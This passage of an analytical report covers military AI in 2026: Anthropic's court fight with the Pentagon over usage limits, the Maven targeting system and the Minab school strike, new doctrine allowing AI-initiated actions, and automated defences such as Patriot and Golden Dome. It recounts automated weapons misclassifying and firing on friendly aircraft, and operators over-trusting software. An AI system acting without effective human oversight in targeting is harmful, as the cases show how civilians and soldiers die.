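On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant a rehearing, because it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive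 in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by 5 December.

### Who may set the limits

The Pentagon argues that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove a company's chief executive. A senior official told Gold that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

The worry is most serious when a decision cannot wait. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits. No commander could sensibly rely on such a call during a missile attack. *Pentagon's AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military tech*, a Fox News opinion article by a former Pentagon official, argues that no company should hold a veto over national defence, but also supports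 keeping a human in the kill chain. *Anthropic Doesn't Decide Our Military's Rules of Engagement* (Van Roo, 2026) likewise argues that a private company should not set such terms. Van Roo runs a defence AI company and may gain when a large competitor loses military work.

This is a good argument against asking a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against a limit both sides agree to in advance, because a customer who dislikes the limit can buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. "The Department of War could just stop using Claude," Lin wrote in March, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

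Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. Amodei wrote to Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on doubts about the Pentagon's skill in running operations. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for defence, but considered today's models too unreliable to control them. A developer's warning is particularly useful to the Pentagon because Hegseth wants to adopt new models within 30 days of release.

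But Anthropic's knowledge is also incomplete. It cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it cannot judge whether a particular weapon would be reliable enough in a particular place. The Pentagon could in principle find out through its own tests.

The case for the limit on surveillance also rests only partly on reliability. Amodei mainly argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He may well be right, but that is a political judgement, and Congress has a better claim than a company to make it.

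The two sides still disagree about what the limits were. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic would not allow its software in "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court's account of the negotiations mentions only the two remaining limits. Anthropic's general usage policy does forbid weapons development, so Michael may have been describing that policy rather than the terms it offered the Pentagon.

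### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement kept guardrails while allowing use "for all lawful purposes", according to Truthdig's *When AI Goes to War*. An analysis of the contract found that the government could still conduct broad surveillance of Americans. Altman said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute, but conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, called the deal's safety measures "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

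A guardrail can be compatible with terms that allow "all lawful purposes" in two ways. It can repeat what the law already forbids, which prohibits nothing new but gives the company grounds to complain of a breach. Or it can be technical, for example by making the model refuse certain requests. After the ruling in Washington, the Pentagon could treat a technical guardrail whose results it disliked as a supply-chain risk.

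Google and xAI had no comparable public fight with the Pentagon. Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil from its launch in December 2025, and Hegseth announced in January that xAI's Grok would join it, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*. In the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. This suggests that Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Hegseth was speaking as the customer in the middle of a negotiation. Google also had fewer restrictions to give up, because it had withdrawn its promise not to build AI for weapons a year earlier. An official told reporters that by August 2026 the Pentagon could install a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

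### China's part in the argument

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or any other rival in the posts announcing the ban. They complained about Anthropic's politics and about a company telling the military what to do. In his January memorandum, Hegseth had justified looser rules by citing a race, so rivalry may have contributed indirectly to the demand for "any lawful use". But nobody has shown that a Chinese weapon or programme prompted the Pentagon to reject these two limits.

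Anthropic's supporters cited competition with China more, as a reason to keep the company as a supplier despite its limits on use. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Another former official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

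American forces used Claude in their first strikes of the war with Iran, hours after Trump's ban. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

### Out of the contract, but not into law

The Pentagon removed the two limits by changing supplier, and by early December Congress had passed no law to replace them. In April the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had not legislated on the military's use of AI models or on their reliability, although some members had introduced bills. Neither court imposed such limits. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but not its right to sell Claude with conditions, and the appeals court ruled on when the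 Pentagon may exclude a supplier.

Some restrictions already exist, as the Pentagon says, but they are not equivalent to Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, while Anthropic's term would have kept Claude out of them. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own if it tells Congress within 30 days. The vendor rules in a June memorandum are executive policy too, so a later administration could withdraw them without a vote.

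The immediate loss may be small, because as of April the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading model, inside an autonomous weapon. The larger danger is that other developers will stop asking for limits. The former officials warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

The strength of that deterrent probably depends on the company. Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, yet it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that sells mainly to the military could hardly afford to refuse.

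## AI targeting in the Iran war and the new US doctrine, February to June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, which still used Claude. That morning a missile, almost certainly American, destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Judging whether AI played any part in the school strike requires knowing what Maven does and what people still do themselves.

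### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven starts by putting many kinds of data on one map, including drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. CSIS reports that the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

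Computer-vision models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts are supposed to check these labels, which are often wrong. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Air Force Times repeats these Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, so newer models may do better.

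Next, a user selects one of the detected objects as a target. Targets can also come from intelligence databases, as the one in Minab did, and these do not have to be detected in imagery. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the attack, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike in the same program and watch the result on a drone or satellite feed. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, this process used to take eight or nine separate systems.

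A person therefore has to confirm the label, choose the target and order the attack. CSIS based its account partly on public demonstrations and unpublished documents from Palantir, Maven's main contractor. These sources show how the approvals should work, but not how long anyone spent on them during the war.

Language models let users question Maven in plain English, search documents and ask for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the programme, said they can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. An anonymous official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

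Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The distinction may be small in practice, since the 18th Airborne Corps had used the same phrase to avoid the word "target" for the locations it sent to Ukraine.

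### How fast the campaign went

Vision of Humanity, a website about peace and conflict, quotes the best-known figures, which come from Central Command. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a CSIS estimate of the later pace, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal count.

| Targets struck | Period | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | First 24 hours | US Central Command |
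| More than 3,000 | First days | The Wall Street Journal |
| 300 to 500 a day | After three weeks | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 | 28 February to 9 April | US Central Command |

The figures are roughly consistent, since 13,000 targets in 41 days is about 317 a day, but none of them measures what AI did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks. Central Command was counting targets that its forces hit. Claude is unlikely to have suggested the same number, so reporters have probably used one figure for several different things.

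Officials have described the software's role only in general terms. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that some officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information and that people made the final decisions, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed.

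CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That may give the software too much credit, since the supply of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day. Maven's effect is easier to see in the planning. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that people familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

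### The school in Minab

The building that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base. Later satellite images show three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

When the bombing of Tehran began, the school's staff telephoned parents to collect their children. Hundreds of pupils are thought to have been in the building by then, and many were still waiting when the missiles hit. The most careful count of the dead, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), is by the London monitoring group Airwars, which identified 157 people: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults. Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least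 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

In March a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the building as military. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. GAO, Congress's auditor, had criticised the system in 2020.

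In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had flagged old records that needed checking, and that commanders set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous sites first, and much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing the same CNN report, adds that a senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it could go on the strike list.

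Two other checks might have caught the mistake, but both were optional. One is target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it. Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

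The other check is a review by specialists in civilian harm, but none of them looked at the Minab site. Hegseth had cut these staff by about 90% across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team from ten people to one, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, said its lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack were already out of date before the cuts, which stopped an effort to update them.

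### Whether AI had any part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But by September, officials were telling Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several failures, along with old intelligence, haste and the staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

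People had classified the school building in Minab as military long before its record went into Maven with many others and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA gave the military wrong data based on old maps. Old data and haste are therefore enough to explain the Minab strike. NDTV's subheading "The Killer AI" goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that an algorithm mistook the school for a base.

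AI may still have made the mistake more likely. The faster staff put together a target list, the less likely anyone is to look at a recent photograph. People who believe that software is checking the data also have less reason to check it themselves. CNN's report complicates this second explanation, because it describes commanders who ignored correct alerts. Both reports could be accurate if the commanders overrode the alerts while more junior staff assumed Maven would catch anything serious.

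Horowitz and Kahn studied this kind of misplaced trust, known as automation bias, in their 2024 paper *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

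The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so trained officers may behave differently. But the middle group resembles the staff who expected Maven to do something that its maker says was not its function. Many of Maven's users must also be fairly new to it. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers a current total of roughly 80,000.

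### What the Pentagon has not published

The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the report would not come out before the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was still going on.

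The last step of the kill chain, assessment, also remained unfinished. Analysts completed the first two stages of the assessment within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One official said the inquiry was meant to replace this review. Cohen's other sources suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment, because a similar review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. They also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although American forces were still attacking Iran and could have used the information to avoid more mistakes.

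As a result, outsiders do not know how many missiles hit the school, who approved the target, or whether anyone looked at a recent image of it. They also do not know how Maven ranked the site or whether Claude processed any information about it.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. If so, someone made a second mistake besides using the old classification. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting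 a civilian building and acted recklessly. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the findings.

Rivalry with China or Russia explains little of this. The haste came from an order for an overwhelming first assault on Iran, and Iran was not ahead of the United States in targeting software. A former Pentagon official blamed the bombing on staff cuts Hegseth had already made and on his emphasis on lethality. The race with other powers contributed at most indirectly, through the general pressure for speed in Hegseth's January memorandum.

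### The April doctrine

In April, a few weeks after announcing the Minab inquiry, the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not announce the doctrine. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified but unpublished document and described it on 25 June in an article that NDTV carried. The only public version dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It then discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The passages that Bloomberg quoted do not specify which actions AI would initiate. Software that started an attack by itself could do far more harm than software that took another satellite picture of a building.

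The doctrine gives two reasons for the change. It says the speed of future war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". This is better evidence about rivalry than Hegseth's January memorandum, because it directly links a smaller role for people to rivals' advances, and the Pentagon did not write the doctrine to win votes or money. But this is only a forecast, and Bloomberg's extracts name no rival or weapon. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years and drew on exercises and war games, so it was probably not a response to any single Chinese programme.

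Doctrine guides commanders and their staffs but does not approve weapons. An autonomous weapon would still need the senior review under Directive 3000.09, although Trump had just ordered the Pentagon to update that directive.

The new text also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. It tells the military not to depend too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking".

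The Joint Staff also expanded the material on reducing civilian harm and called this one of the key updates. It is unclear whether Minab influenced the change. The Pentagon had already cut nine-tenths of the staff who work on civilian harm, and Central Command entered the war with one specialist, though it later refilled a handful of posts. The safeguard is therefore probably weaker in practice than before the cuts, even though the written guidance is stronger.

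When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the new chapter describes the future. But the assurance is weak because the Pentagon can decide which decisions count as critical. Another official told NOTUS that a human operator had always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09, but the directive does not require this.

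The strike on Minab also shows that having a human in the loop guarantees little. Several people were in the loop that day, and at least one senior officer apparently had to approve the use of data that the software had marked as old.

### The agent network

Also on 25 June, the Pentagon announced that it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Stanley said "an interoperable network of AI agents" would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. This appears to be the Agent Network Hegseth ordered in January.

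An agent can carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each. It might detect a change in a satellite image, look up the site's record and propose a strike before any analyst asks about the site. If the Pentagon wants systems in which AI initiates action, agents are an obvious way to build them. It is unclear from Stanley's statement whether these agents will initiate action or only answer questions.

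Agents could also help prevent another Minab. Some targeting experts want software to compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This might well have worked at Minab, because an outdoor play area at the school appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Since the strike, Palantir has enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies.

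If CNN's sources are right, commanders had a warning before the strike and went ahead. Another automatic flag will help only if someone has to act on it, for example by getting a new image before the site can stay on the list. That would take time, and the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created in January could waive the requirement unless Congress wrote it into law.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, worries that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reaches a decision. Planning used to involve many specialists who checked one another's work, he says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Planners in the Iran war were asking software which targets to attack as well as how to attack them. Directive 3000.09 did not require a senior review for either use, and members of the House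 have proposed to close that gap.

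## Automated defence against missiles, drones and cyberattacks, 2025 to 2026

Armed forces automated their defences decades before they used AI to plan attacks, mainly because a crew under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. The officers who planned the strikes on Iran, by contrast, could have taken another day to check a building.

### A time budget for one missile

The tightest deadline comes from trying to destroy an intercontinental missile in its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning and it has not yet released its warhead. Lamb (2026), in *Golden Dome*, sets out the steps, using figures from a 2003 study by the American Physical Society (APS), an association of physicists. North Korea's Hwasong-18 has to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle, so a defender would have to hit it before then:

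| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | 30 | 128 |
| Calculate the missile's path | 15 | 113 |
| Work out what kind of missile it is, and whether this is a test or an attack | 30 | 83 |
| Fly an interceptor to the missile | 45 to 75 | 8 to 38 |

Anyone deciding whether to fire would have only the 8 to 38 seconds left over. To reach Fairbanks, Alaska, the missile needs to burn for only 137 seconds. That leaves at most 17 seconds to decide, and in the worst case the interceptor arrives 13 seconds too late. A missile launched from a submarine could hit an American city after burning for only 100 seconds. Even if no time were spent deciding, the interceptor would have 25 seconds to reach it, which Lamb calls a practical impossibility.

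Eight seconds is enough time for a person to press a button, but hardly enough to check whether the software has mistaken a space launch for an attack. The defender has more time if it waits, because the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, but by then the attacker may have released dozens of decoys around it. Once the warhead starts to fall back through the atmosphere, the defender has less than a minute.

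### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly.

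John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army judged it a success. Lamb finds no clear evidence that Patriot intercepted any Scuds in that war. The Army still came to trust the system and then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

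On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery sent an electronic request for identification, got no response, and fired in self-defence as its rules allowed. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, as Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament.

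FlightGlobal reported that the battery's operators were newly trained and that it was working alone because vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. The software's criteria for this kind of missile were also very broad, according to The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an article on an Australian Army website. According to the article, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was misclassified. That is longer than the Hwasong-18's boost phase, so lack of time does not fully explain the mistake. MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

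Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that automatic mode could not fire before someone had double-checked. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

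The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that the two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the invasion. After 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later increased oversight of decisions to fire, rehearsed similar incidents in training and taught operators to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that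 soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and that the same mistakes recurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" by the lack of a robust fix for the underlying weakness, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

A human on the loop may therefore add little. One general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks people are bad at this kind of supervision, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He still supports automation against large missile salvos, because a crew that checked every shot would be overwhelmed.

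### Golden Dome and its dial

Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, on 27 January 2025. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) quotes the order's requirement for "proliferated space-based interceptors", which would hit missiles in their boost phase. It traces the idea to an Air Force programme of 1961. Golden Dome would connect the interceptors to new satellites and radars and to existing defences on land and at sea, including Patriot. The Pentagon has not published the full design.

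The first stage, due in 2028, is much more modest than the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it would mostly use equipment the Pentagon already owns to deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike meant to kill America's leaders, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Lasers and other newer technology would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than today's interceptors in Alaska with extra batteries around key sites.

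AI would have a part in nearly every step of Golden Dome's operation. In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, Guetlein says that the system must combine data from all the sensors, pick the best weapon for each threat, carry out the shot and assess the damage. Operators would be able to set how much of this is automatic, "from none to fully automated". The Pentagon also wants software that can sort missile-threat data within five seconds, and preferably two, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Faster processing could give people a little more time to respond, although it cannot make a missile visible any sooner.

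Guetlein has said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger that shift. They recommend copying Israel's automatic air-raid warnings, for which people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Advance rules are a good idea, but a mistaken shot from orbit might destroy another country's space rocket in the middle of a crisis, which is far more serious than sending people to a shelter unnecessarily. Guetlein's plan would also give people the least control during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most damage.

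### Tests, contracts and money

Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the contracts so far pay for interceptors, satellites and launches, but not for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon. That seems a little harsh. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the first two large tests, one in New Mexico in June, concentrated on command software and new links between sensors and weapons. Nine companies are helping to develop the command network. But the Pentagon has released few details, so outsiders do not know how often the software was wrong.

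The Space Force has given 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for prototypes of space-based interceptors. The companies must pass four stages: test components, build a prototype that can go into space, show that it works there, and show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. In August Guetlein said that all the companies looked set to pass the first stage, though he had not yet seen the results. On 30 November Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the software part after poor results, and two more from the part that covers firing an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX is still competing to build hardware. The Pentagon has therefore kept at least one demanding test despite the programme's very tight deadline.

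Congress had provided about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion through reconciliation and only about $400 million in the regular budget, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). Congress has not passed a reconciliation bill, so nearly all of that money is in doubt. In late November the Trump administration asked Congress for another $5 billion, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：SpaceX被踢出“金穹”系统太空导弹拦截器研发竞标* (2026). Further tests depend on the 2027 money, so a budget dispute in Washington could delay them.

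### What physicists doubt

Estimates of the total cost differ mainly because they cover different systems:

| Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $175 billion | Trump, May 2025 | The whole system, ready in about three years |
| $185 billion | Guetlein | Work up to 2035 |
| $1.2 trillion | Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | 20 years of a system that does what the order asks |
| $3.6 trillion | Taxpayers for Common Sense, a critic of the project | 20 years of a more expansive system |

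The figure of $3.6 trillion is from Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026). CBO, which works for Congress, had to invent its own design because the Pentagon has not released one. Its version has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only 10 missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Satellites in such low orbits keep moving round the Earth, so most are out of reach of any given launch. Air resistance also brings each one down after about five years, so the United States would need some 30,000 over two decades.

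Guetlein replied that CBO had not estimated the cost of "what we're building". He told Congress in April that the final design might leave out space-based interceptors because of their cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Without them, CBO's total would fall to about $450 billion, which is still more than twice Guetlein's figure but covers a longer period.

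Lamb, who chaired the APS's 2025 study of missile defence, calculates that stopping 10 solid-fuel missiles launched together would take about 60,000 interceptors, nearly eight times CBO's number. The estimates probably differ partly because Lamb allows for launches from anywhere, while CBO considered a regional enemy such as North Korea. Decoys complicate hitting warheads later, as they coast through space. America's existing interceptors for this purpose have failed about half of their 20 tests over 24 years, and the Pentagon never tried them against several warheads at once.

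The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed an earlier APS study with similar conclusions, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls a layered defence "achievable today", and Guetlein maintains that space-based interceptors are physically effective but says it is unclear whether they are affordable. The physicists have the better case about a shield against Russia or China, and CBO also thinks those countries could overwhelm its design. The physicists' case is weaker against the 2028 goal, because even an unreliable defence might deter a country with only a few missiles.

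### Why rivals may fear a shield

Israel's missile defences are the best tested in the world, but they are built to stop weapons with shorter ranges than intercontinental missiles. Iron Dome intercepts 80 to 90% of the short-range rockets it engages, and it engages about half of those fired. Lamb concludes that it stops only about 40% overall, but this somewhat understates its performance because Iron Dome is designed not to engage rockets heading for open ground. Israel and the United States together stopped about 60 to 80% of Iran's medium-range missiles. An intercontinental missile flies more than twice as fast as those, and a single nuclear warhead that got through could destroy a city.

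Russia has kept interceptors around Moscow since Soviet times, and China has tested its own. Much less is public about how far software controls them. American officials have sometimes overstated rivals' progress. In February 2026 General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said that "our adversaries have already put interceptors in space". A spokesperson later told TWZ that he was referring to anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or from aircraft, and to a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm, none of which can defend against intercontinental missiles.

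A missile defence can alarm a rival even if it could not stop a full attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 300 long-range missiles and its enemy can intercept 10. In an all-out attack, the defence would hardly matter. But if the enemy struck first and destroyed 280 of the missiles on the ground, it could intercept half of the remaining 20. The first country might then doubt that it could still deter an attack, and build more missiles. This is the security dilemma again, and the side building missiles has the financial advantage, since the APS estimates that countering one extra missile from space costs about 1,000 times as much as the missile.

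The rival could also build missiles that burn faster. American designs from the 1980s burned for about 60 seconds, less than the 75 seconds that the APS allowed for detecting and identifying a launch. A defender trying to stop such a missile would have no time for a person to decide, so competition could remove human approval even if both governments wanted to keep it.

### Drones and the price of a shot

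Drones are slower than missiles, and the main difficulty is often identifying them. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that in December 2023 drones flew over an American base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody there had authority to act. The next month, an attack drone reached a base in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired at it, and it killed three soldiers. The Patriot crews had made the opposite mistake and fired on friendly aircraft. Making it easier for crews to fire would help prevent another attack like the one in Jordan, but it would put friendly aircraft at more risk.

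Defenders also have to worry about cost. In the Red Sea, warships shot down hundreds of drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, using interceptors that cost a hundred times more than their targets. Firing one can still be worthwhile, because a ship and its crew are worth far more than an interceptor. But a navy that keeps firing them may run out before its enemy runs out of drones.

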